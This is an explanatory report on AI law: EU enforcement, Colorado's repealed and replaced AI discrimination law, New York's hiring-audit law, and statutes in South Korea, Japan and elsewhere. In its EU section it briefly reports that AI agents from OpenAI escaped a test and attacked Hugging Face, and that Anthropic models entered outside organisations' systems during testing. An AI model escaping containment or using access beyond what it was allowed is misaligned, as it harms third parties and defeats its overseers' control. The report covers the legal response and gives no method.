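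The European Commission's AI Office has few people for this work. Before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 staff dealt with AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Commission then added 38 people, AP reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Pour Demain, a think tank cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. The Commission can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure facilities to test models itself.

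Employees can report their company to the AI Office anonymously, and businesses that build on a model can file a complaint there against its developer. But the general complaints tool does not accept complaints about the duties in Articles 53 to 55, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

Within weeks of gaining its new powers, the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Mätzler's firm represents developers in these proceedings, and the later date falls on the weekend when the Commission made the requests public. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety, and about 20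 others had received questions on copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes her as confirming that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among the recipients.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the summer's incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Both companies informed the Commission before disclosing the incidents publicly, according to officials cited in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express). *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes OpenAI's notice as a formal serious-incident report.

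The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies, and how the two companies had since changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the replies arrived on 24 November.

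It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, and several lawyers conclude that this exemption covers the summer's tests. A Commission official disagrees, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, and says the Act can apply if a model escapes from a test and the escape affects the EU market. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a planned trial outside the laboratory, and an escape hardly fits that definition.

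The Commission has better arguments. Article 55 explicitly covers systemic risks that arise from a model's development, and the guidelines treat a model's life cycle as starting with its main training run. On this reading, a company must manage the risks of its internal tests if it later sells the model in the EU. The exemption also ends once a model is on the market. OpenAI traced the attack to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a second, unreleased model (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU, it can invoke the exemption only for the unreleased model. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report this incident but that the duty may not cover similar ones in future. Herbosch is a member of the Commission's scientific panel.

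Timing could also make it harder for the Commission to impose a fine, because OpenAI's duties already applied in July but the power to fine did not begin until August. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a company's risk assessment was still inadequate after that power began.

In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. They said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Such a case would also be politically difficult, because President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.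 As of early December 2026, it has not announced any formal proceedings, finding of a breach or fine under these rules.

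## Why did Colorado repeal its law on high-risk AI before it took effect?

Colorado's law of May 2024 would have made companies responsible for preventing discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The governor signed it despite doubts, and legislators twice failed to agree on how to amend it. In May 2026, less than seven weeks before the law's start date, they replaced it with a narrower one that mainly gives people information and a chance to contest a decision. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI added pressure at the end, but a draft of the replacement already existed when xAI sued.

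### An early test in New York City

New York City had tried a more modest law of this kind, Local Law 144 of 2021, which covers software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, after two delays. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

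The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 warrants a closer look for possible discrimination. Local Law 144 makes employers publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so it doesn't stop anyone from using a tool that scores 0.7, though other discrimination laws might.

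The law also leaves employers a lot of room to decide that it does not apply to them. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Two employers can therefore run the same program and have different duties. The supermarket chain in the earlier example could avoid the audit by having its recruiters give the program's score no more weight than the interview, and no outsider would know whether they did.

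For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job seeker would. They searched in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some employers may not use such tools. Others may have decided that their tool falls outside the law, or may have posted the report where a student could not find it in half an hour. Employers can also email notices to candidates after they apply, and the students did not apply. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders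 can count the companies that comply but cannot tell how many of the rest are violating the law. The sample also consisted largely of firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

The published audits are probably not typical either. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This can be rational, because a bad published ratio is useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue the employer, while an employer that publishes nothing risks only a fine if the city notices.

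New York City was unlikely to notice violations of its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department that enforces it, covering the law's first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's complaint hotline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

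*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells such audits, points out that all 32 companies had published an audit. The 17 problems therefore show that published audits can be poor, but they don't measure violations among companies that published nothing. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because it relied on complaints and received few. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full but declined to study why people rarely complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints.

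### What Colorado's 2024 law required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) went further, covering consequential decisions in general, not only those about jobs. A system was high-risk if it made such a decision or was a "substantial factor" in one, meaning that it helped with the decision and could change the outcome. The supermarket could not have avoided this definition by giving the interview equal weight.

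The law would have required both the developer of a high-risk system (the "provider" in EU law) and its deployer to use reasonable care to protect people from known and reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". This central duty covered unlawful differential treatment or impact based on race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. "Impact" includes unintended effects. For example, a lender's program that isn't given an applicant's race can still reject Black applicants more often because it uses their postcodes, and the lender would have had to watch for this.

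Reasonable care is a flexible standard that courts apply in negligence cases. To make it more predictable, the law listed specific duties, and a company that fulfilled them was presumed to have used reasonable care. The attorney general could still try to prove otherwise.

A developer had to tell its customers what kind of data it had trained the system on, how it had tested the system for discrimination, and where the system was likely to fail. It also had to publish a summary of how it managed these risks. If it learned that its system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to inform the attorney general and its customers.

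The law required more of deployers than of developers. Each deployer needed a risk management programme and had to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a major change to the system. The assessment had to describe the system's purpose, data and performance, and analyse whether the system posed a risk of discrimination. A deployer that discovered discrimination had to report it to the attorney general within 90 days. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the programme and the assessment if they used the system as its developer intended, did not train it on their own data, and shared any suitable assessment from the developer.

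The law also required deployers to notify the people affected before a decision. If the decision went against them, the deployer had to give the main reasons, including how much the system contributed and where its data came from. The law also gave them the right to correct wrong data and to appeal, with human review if technically feasible.

Only the attorney general could have enforced the law. Penalties would have been up to $20,000 per violation, according to *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (Cahill, 2026). A company would have had a defence if it found a violation through its own testing, an internal review or user feedback, fixed it, and otherwise followed a recognised risk management standard. Impact assessments would not have been public, but the attorney general could have demanded them.

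### Two years of attempts to change it

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the bill on 17 May 2024 and immediately urged legislators in a letter to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect, the National Law Review reports. They had more than 20 months, since the law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser, whose office would have had to enforce the law, also warned that a patchwork of state rules would make it harder to build a strong technology sector, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026).

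In spring 2025 Senator Robert Rodriguez, the main sponsor of the law, introduced a bill to narrow the law's definitions and exempt more companies. Business and consumer groups could not agree on the changes, and he withdrew the bill about a week later. By then Polis and Weiser were asking for a delay, together with a US senator, two members of Congress and the mayor of Denver. All of them were Democrats, though accounts of the conflict often focus on Musk and the Trump administration. KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) reports that xAI quotes these Democrats with approval in its complaint.

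Legislators tried again in a special session in August 2025. The talks broke down over how developers and deployers should share liability, and the legislature changed only the start date, to 30 June 2026. Polis then convened a working group, which published a draft replacement on 17 March 2026.

### The lawsuit

xAI sued Weiser in federal court on 9 April, before anyone had introduced that draft as a bill. It asked the court to block the law on four constitutional grounds:

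- **Free speech.** The law would force xAI to retrain its chatbot Grok to reflect Colorado's views on fairness, and to publish statements about bias that it did not want to make.
- **Interstate commerce.** The law would regulate work done entirely outside Colorado, where xAI has no offices.
- **Vagueness.** Companies could not tell what the law demanded, because key terms were undefined.
- **Equal protection.** The law exempted the use of AI to widen a pool of applicants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", while it penalised other unequal effects.

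The free speech argument is a serious one, since courts have not settled how far a chatbot's output is protected speech. But the law would have applied to much less of what Grok does than xAI suggested in its complaint. A developer's duty of care extended only to the "intended and contracted uses" of a high-risk system, and a chatbot with a suitable use policy was not high-risk unless it was a substantial factor in a consequential decision. Answering questions about history or politics would not have made Grok high-risk. If xAI had sold Grok to banks to assess borrowers, it would have had to deal with bias in those assessments.

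The complaint is also partly wrong about the missing definitions. According to Cahill's summary, xAI said the law did not define terms including "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "algorithmic discrimination", but the law defines both at length. It does not define "historical discrimination". A company could more fairly complain that the definitions did not settle hard cases, such as how large a difference in approval rates is unlawful.

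Two weeks after xAI sued, the US Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side, and the court agreed. The department argued only that the law violates equal protection, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). The department said that a company that must prevent unequal outcomes has to treat people differently by race or sex, and that the law's diversity exemption openly permits this. The intervention appears to have been the first federal attempt to void a state AI law since President Trump's Executive Order 14365 called for such challenges, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026).

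If the duty to avoid unjustified unequal effects is unconstitutional, as the department's first point implies, much older laws are in danger too. US employment law has restricted practices with such effects since 1971, whether or not the employer meant to discriminate, and Colorado's law prohibited only effects that were already unlawful. The exemption was easier to attack because it named diversity as a permitted purpose, although it covered only efforts to expand the pool of applicants, not the choice among them.

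Colorado repealed the law before the court had to decide any of this. On 27 April Weiser agreed not to enforce the law while legislators considered a replacement (Konnath, 2026, *Colo. AG Agrees To Pause Enforcement Of Landmark AI Law*). The new bill, SB 26-189, appeared within days. The legislature passed it with support from both parties on 12 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

The working group had finished its draft three weeks before xAI sued, so the lawsuit alone does not explain the repeal, despite the speed of those two weeks. The governor and the attorney general had wanted a weaker law since 2024, and the legislature had already postponed the original once. The lawsuit made another failure to change the law more serious, because Colorado would have had to defend in court a law that its own leaders disliked.

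### What changed, duty by duty

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) uses the term "automated decision-making technology" instead of high-risk AI. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

| | 2024 law (never applied) | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those that could change the outcome of a consequential decision | Those whose output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome |
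| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No such duty; existing discrimination laws apply |
| Risk programme and yearly impact assessment | Required of most deployers | None |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Developer's information for deployers | Uses, data, limits and tests for bias | Uses, data, limits and instructions for human review |
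| Notice before a decision | Individual notice with a description of the system | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
| Explanation of an unfavourable decision | Principal reasons, the system's contribution, and its data | Within 30 days, a description of the decision and the system's role; details of the system and data on request |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes, but not of scores, predictions or opinions |
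| Human review | If technically feasible | As far as commercially reasonable |
| Chance to fix a violation | A defence for companies that found and fixed it themselves | 60 days after a warning, until 2030 |
| Private lawsuits under the law | No | No |

The biggest loss is the set of duties that would have applied before anyone complained. The new law does not require a company to test its system for bias or even ask whether the system discriminates. The remaining duties deal mostly with individual decisions.

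A few provisions are stricter than in the 2024 law, which did not say what a human review should involve. The new law requires the reviewer to be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the relevant evidence and not simply default to the system's output. Few laws address automation bias so directly. The new law also sets a deadline for explanations and no longer treats small companies differently.

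It also settles the liability question over which the 2025 talks failed. If a person wins a discrimination case over an automated decision, the court divides the fault between developer and deployer according to what each did wrong. The developer is liable only for uses it intended or marketed. Neither side can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination, so software firms can no longer pass this risk on to their customers. Holland & Knight (2026) say companies should therefore review their contracts with AI vendors at once.

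Enforcement will be limited. The legislature gave the attorney general's office $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time post. The office can hardly inspect companies at random, so it will depend on complaints, as New York City did, although people who receive an explanation and instructions will at least know there is something to complain about. The office must also give a company 60 days to fix a violation before bringing a case, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

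The attorney general still has to adopt rules on explanations, correction and human review by 1 January 2027. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that a public hearing on the drafts was scheduled for 26 October. xAI's lawsuit continued after the repeal, and *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) warned that it could delay the new law. The case is weaker now because the new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination and the diversity exemption. The remaining disclosure duties resemble those that lenders have met for decades.

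### One rejected loan applicant

Suppose a nurse in Pueblo applies to an online lender for a $15,000 car loan. A scoring program rates her too risky, partly because her file wrongly lists an unpaid debt, and the lender turns her down.

Under the 2024 law, the lender would have told her in advance that it used the program. After the refusal it would have had to give her the principal reasons, the program's part in the decision and the sources of its data. She could have had the debt removed and appealed to a human. (A bank might have been exempt, if its regulators already examined its AI under equally strict rules.)

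Under the 2026 law, a link on the application page may be a loan applicant's only advance warning that a program will be involved in the decision. If the lender refuses her, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the program's role, and to explain how she can find out more. She will probably learn the reasons anyway, because federal credit law entitles her to them. The new law lets lenders combine the two notices if the federal one also contains what Colorado requires. A rejected job applicant has no comparable federal right, so losing the right to the "principal reasons" matters more in hiring than in lending.

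The nurse can still have the debt removed. She cannot demand a correction of the score itself, but she can ask a person to reconsider the decision with the right data. The new wording could make that review harder to get. A person can nearly always reread a loan application, so the lender would have struggled to avoid a review under "technically feasible." It could much more easily argue that a review is not "commercially reasonable" for a small loan that a program approves or rejects in seconds.

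Now suppose her file is correct, but the program marks down everyone in her mostly Latino neighbourhood. She cannot discover this from a single refusal, however well the lender explains it. The 2024 law would have required the lender to check for such a pattern every year and to tell the attorney general if it found unlawful discrimination, but the 2026 law doesn't require anyone to check. If she suspects discrimination, she can sue under older laws, which don't let the lender use the program as an excuse, but first she needs evidence about other people's applications.

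### The case against the original law, and for it

Business critics objected most to the duty of care. They argued that a company could take every step the law listed and still face a claim that it should have foreseen some discriminatory effect. They also thought the law was too broad, since it applied to any landlord or clinic using a program that "could" change an outcome. They pointed out that many of these deployers buy their software and cannot see how it works, and that discrimination was already illegal. Polis shared some of these concerns and worried that the law would "deter competition in an open market".

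Some of this criticism is persuasive. A dental practice that buys a hiring tool cannot easily judge the tool's training data, and a standard such as reasonable care becomes clear only after years of court cases or detailed rules, neither of which existed. But the law addressed part of the criticism. Developers had to supply the information that deployers lacked, the smallest deployers could skip the assessments, and companies that met the listed requirements were presumed to have used reasonable care unless shown otherwise. Legislators could have made that presumption conclusive, or applied the duties first to developers and large employers, but they removed the duty of reasonable care altogether.

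Defenders of the original law included the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, along with consumer groups and trade unions. They mainly argue that discrimination by software shows up in statistics, which companies have and individuals do not. A law that relies on notices therefore leaves the search for discrimination to the people least able to do it. Older discrimination laws have the same weakness, since someone has to suspect a violation before using them. Those laws have also become less reliable at the federal level, because in April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases about unintended unequal effects.

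New York's experience partly supports the defenders. Notices there reached few people, and job seekers hardly ever complained. But New York also required annual bias audits, and these did not work well either, because employers decided for themselves whether they were covered and the city seldom checked. Colorado's broader definition would have solved the problem of coverage but not the lack of checking, since companies would have assessed themselves and kept the results private until the attorney general asked. The 2024 law might have led large, cautious companies to test their systems, but it probably would not have changed much at companies that did not expect to be asked for their results.

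### What survived in other states

Colorado's original design has not spread. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. Elsewhere, legislators have mostly kept the notices or the ban on discrimination and dropped the duty to search for bias.

Texas moved furthest from the Colorado model. An early draft of its law included a duty of care and impact assessments, but the final version, HB 149, has neither. The law took effect in January 2026 and forbids anyone to develop or use AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. An unequal effect is not enough to prove intent. The lender in Pueblo would probably not violate this rule, because nobody there meant to give Latino applicants lower scores. The Texas attorney general enforces the law and must first give companies 60 days to fix a violation.

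Illinois took the opposite view of intent in a law that covers only employment. Since January 2026, an employer there violates civil rights law if its use of AI has a discriminatory effect, and it may not use postcodes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). It must also tell employees that it uses AI for employment decisions, though the state has postponed the rules on what that notice should contain. Illinois thus bans the discrimination that Colorado wanted companies to prevent, but doesn't prescribe how to prevent it.

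Connecticut's SB 5 of 2026 comes closest to Colorado's new law, though its rules for automated decisions apply only to employment and start in October 2027. Employers will have to tell applicants and staff that they use an automated tool, what it is called, what it helps decide, and which personal data it analyses. Earlier versions of the bill also required employers to give the main reasons for an unfavourable decision, but legislators removed this requirement. The law does not require employers to audit their tools for bias, but it gives them an incentive to do so, because courts may consider tests for bias when they judge a discrimination claim. Since October 2026, a separate provision has required employers to state in their official notices of mass layoffs whether AI played a part.

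California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, a bill on automated management, in October 2025. Senator Jerry McNerney returned in early 2026 with a narrower bill, SB 947. As introduced, it barred employers from disciplining or dismissing workers solely on the output of an automated system and required a person to verify that output independently. Colorado also kept human review, but a person there can ask for it after a decision goes against them, while McNerney's bill requires it before a worker is fired.

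## What have South Korea, Japan and other countries enacted?

South Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan have passed AI laws that borrow from the EU model, and Italy has added national rules to the EU's. Japan's law carries no penalties, China regulates AI mainly through agency rules, and the United Kingdom has no general AI statute. South Korea's law is the broadest of these, covering risky uses, AI-generated content and the most capable models, but the South Korean government has narrowed it through guidelines and suspended fines for at least the first year.

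### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Framework Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. An earlier bill would have let companies launch AI products first and left regulation for later. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) reports that civil society groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected, and that the bill lapsed in 2024. The final version dropped that principle and adapted much of the EU's design, with lighter duties and many provisions that promote the AI industry. It exempts AI for defence and national security (Future of Privacy Forum, *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*).

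The Act's "high-impact AI" category is the counterpart to the EU's high-risk category. It covers systems that can significantly affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights and that operate in a listed area. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, a translation of the opening articles, lists ten areas: energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, police use of biometric data, decisions such as hiring and lending, transport, public services, and the assessment of schoolchildren. The government can add others by decree.

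A company decides for itself whether its system is high-impact, and can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT if unsure. If it is high-impact, the company must manage the system's risks, explain its results as far as technically feasible, protect users, assign people to oversee it and keep records. The company must also try to assess the effects on fundamental rights, but faces no penalty if it doesn't. The Act bans no uses of AI outright.

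As written, this category covers the CV-screening program from the earlier example, but the ministry's guidelines include only fully automated hiring. If a recruiter made the final decision, the program would probably fall outside the category, though it would still be high-risk in the EU.

Even if the program hired people without a recruiter, the software firm would owe most of its duties to "users", and the ministry counts the supermarket as the user because it receives the product. The supermarket would have no duties of its own, and the job applicant would have almost no protection. Park points out that the law would make a small supplier protect a large customer that could protect itself by contract. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which may still decide that employers have duties too.

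The labelling rules affect many more companies. Anyone who offers a generative AI service must tell users in advance that it uses AI, and must mark what it produces. Inside a chatbot or image generator, a logo on the screen is enough. Content that users download or share needs either a label people can see or hear or a machine-readable mark. A service that uses the machine-readable mark must also tell the user at least once that AI made the content. Realistic deepfakes always need a label that people can notice.

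These duties fall on the companies that provide AI services. According to *Could you be fined for AI content?* (Cho, 2026), a person who uses such a service to make a deepfake doesn't have to label it, and neither do broadcasters and publishers that only use AI tools. Someone who wants to deceive others can crop out a visible mark. Other Korean laws punish some of the worst uses, such as sexual deepfakes.

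The third set of duties concerns safety and applies to systems that reach a threshold of training compute. A government decree under the Act sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, as in the American state laws. To be covered, a system must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose a risk of broad and significant harm to people's lives, safety or rights. Its developer must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor and respond to safety accidents, and report to the ministry on what it has done.

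The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported in January 2026 that the ministry knew of no model anywhere that met these criteria. Training compute is unlikely to be the reason, because Epoch AI had estimated xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 operations and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10^26. The other two criteria are vague enough to give the ministry much choice over which models it regulates.

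Large foreign companies must also appoint a representative in South Korea. The thresholds include annual revenue of 1 trillion won (about $680 million) and an average of a million daily users in the country. Officials expect the requirement to affect only a handful of companies, such as Google and OpenAI.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users about AI in advance, failing to appoint a representative, and ignoring an order to correct a violation. A developer that neglects its safety duties is therefore fined only if it also ignores an order to correct the violation. Even the maximum fine for OpenAI would be less than the €60,000 that the ten-person software firm could face under the EU Act.

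Companies do not face even these fines yet. The ministry announced a grace period of at least one year for fines, corrective orders and investigations, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. Investigations into serious matters, such as deaths or human rights abuses, are exempt from the pause. The pause could end in January 2027, but the ministry has said it may extend the period.

### Objections and the first year

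Start-ups complained that they had to comply before they knew what the law required. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) reports that 98% of 101 AI start-ups surveyed by Startup Alliance, an industry group, said they were not ready. The group published the survey in December 2025. The government did not issue the final decree until 21 January, the day before the law took effect, and it issued most of the guidelines a day later. Start-ups also objected that the Act makes no allowance for a company's size. "Why do we have to be the first to do this?" asked Lim Jung-wook, the group's co-head, in The News International's *South Korea passes world's first comprehensive AI law, reshaping global regulation*.

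One legislator proposed a three-year delay, but the bill got too little support in committee. In December 2025 the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised flexible enforcement (Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*).

Civil society groups, by contrast, wanted bans like those in the EU and criticised the law for protecting the businesses that buy AI more than the people it affects. The Human Rights Commission opposed any postponement. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* argued that the draft decree made the regulatory part of the law largely symbolic.

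Park, a law professor who advised the ministry in 2021 against copying the EU, criticises the Act and would prefer separate rules for each sector. He says the ministry, which also regulates telecoms, chose a general law partly to extend its own authority, then interpreted it narrowly when it threatened to burden too many industries. Like the civil society groups, he wants the law to protect affected people instead of "users". A presidential council that includes Park has told the ministry to draft that change.

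The first year supports the view that the law reaches few risky systems. By mid-September the ministry had received only about ten requests to confirm whether a system was high-impact, according to 서울신문's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다* (2026). Labelling caused more trouble, accounting for 212 of the 461 online queries to the ministry's help desk, 조 reported later that month in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (2026). The ministry is rewriting its guidelines on high-impact AI and aims to finish in January 2027.

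The amendments made so far mostly promote the industry. Since July 2026 public bodies have had to consider AI products first when buying, and the state has had to support people who struggle to use AI (이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026)). Another amendment, due in April 2027, will require companies and institutions to share the training data they create in government projects, except personal data and trade secrets (이, in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*).

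Legislators have proposed bigger changes. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills proposed between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate and control models that threaten national security. Another would make companies limit in advance what their AI agents may do. A third would add AI that assigns work or manages staff to the high-impact category. Others would loosen the labelling rules, for example by exempting simple photo edits.

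Businesses want the rules cut further. In October the Federation of Korean Industries proposed 19 changes and objected that AI for a company's internal use faces the same rules as AI for customers (박 (2026), in *사내용 AI까지 규제?*). The guidelines already exempt much internal use, but a company can't be sure a court would agree.

### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The law created an AI Strategy Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and all cabinet ministers attend, and required the government to draw up a national AI plan. The cabinet adopted the first plan in December 2025.

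Companies that develop or use AI must cooperate with government policy. If AI harms people's rights, the government can investigate and offer guidance or advice, but the Act provides no fine for a company that ignores it. Other laws, including those on copyright, personal data and crime, still apply.

Japan's AI Act responded to two conflicting concerns. The country was behind in both AI investment and use: in a 2023 government survey, only 9% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States and 56% in China. But many Japanese people were uneasy about AI and wanted rules. An expert panel recommended that the government rely on existing laws and voluntary measures, and add binding rules only where these fell short. The Act follows that advice. It lets the government learn about problems without making companies fear the cost of adopting AI. This approach may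 work well with Japanese firms that depend on good relations with the ministries, but a foreign developer with no office in Tokyo has less reason to cooperate.

### Italy, Vietnam and Kazakhstan

Italy's Law 132 of 23 September 2025 took effect on 10 October 2025. The EU AI Act already binds companies in Italy, so the law deals mainly with matters that the Act leaves to member states. Doctors and judges must make the final decisions in their work. Professionals must tell clients when they use AI, and employers must tell workers. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI services. The law also made it a crime, punishable by one to five years in prison, to harm someone by spreading deceptive AI-made images, video or audio of them without their consent. South Korea's AI law does not punish people who spread deepfakes.

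Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law, Law 134/2025/QH15, on 10 December 2025, which took effect on 1 March 2026. It applies to Vietnamese and foreign organisations whose AI activities take place in the country, except for defence, security and intelligence work. Providers must classify their systems as high, medium or low risk, and high-risk systems need a conformity assessment before use. Systems already in operation have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health care, education and finance. Violations can lead to administrative fines or criminal charges, but the law leaves the amounts to other legislation. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the organisation using it must compensate the victim first, and may then be able to recover the money from the supplier.

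Kazakhstan's president signed an AI law on 17 November 2025. It took effect on 18 January 2026, four days before South Korea's, though many reports call the Korean law the first of its kind in force. The Kazakh law sorts systems into three levels of risk and bans several practices that the EU also prohibits, including social scoring and manipulation that bypasses a person's awareness. Owners of AI systems must manage risks, tell people when a product or service uses AI, and label synthetic content. Penalties under the country's code on administrative offences amount to a few thousand dollars at most, even for a large company.

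### China and the United Kingdom

In China, only the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee can pass statutes. The Interim Measures for generative AI rank lower because the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued them, in July 2023, under existing cybersecurity, data and privacy laws. Agencies can act faster than the legislature, and they finalized these measures three months after publishing a draft. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must prevent illegal content, use lawfully obtained training data, and pass a security assessment if their service could influence public opinion. The measures mostly refer to the older laws for penalties. China has issued separate agency rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and the labelling of AI-generated content. A group of Chinese scholars drafted a general AI law in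 2024, but Park thinks it is unlikely to be adopted.

China's legislature added an article on AI when it amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. The article, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting research on algorithms, building up training data and computing power, improving ethical rules, and monitoring AI's risks. It is a statement of policy and gives companies no new duties.

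The United Kingdom's 2023 white paper left AI to existing regulators in each field. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by early 2026. In March 2025, Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, reintroduced his private member's bill to create a central AI authority. It did not get past its formal first reading that year, and such bills rarely become law without government support.

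### The laws compared

| Country | Scope | Strongest duty | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | High-impact uses, generative AI, and advanced models above 10^26 operations | Manage risks throughout the life of an advanced model and report to the ministry | 30 million won (about $20,000), suspended until at least January 2027 | 22 January 2026 |
| Japan | Development and use of AI in general | Cooperate with government policy | None | June 2025; in full from September 2025 |
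| Italy | National rules for work, health care, justice, minors and deepfakes | Keep final medical and judicial decisions with people | Five years in prison for harmful deepfakes | 10 October 2025 |
| Vietnam | AI systems at three levels of risk | Conformity assessment for high-risk systems | No amount in the law itself | 1 March 2026; later for existing systems |
| Kazakhstan | AI systems at three levels of risk | Refrain from banned practices | A few thousand dollars | 18 January 2026 |
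| China (2023 measures) | Generative AI services for the public | Security assessment for services that could influence public opinion | Depends on the older law violated | 15 August 2023 |
| United Kingdom | No general AI statute | None | None | Not applicable |

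## What was in California's SB 1047, and why was it vetoed?

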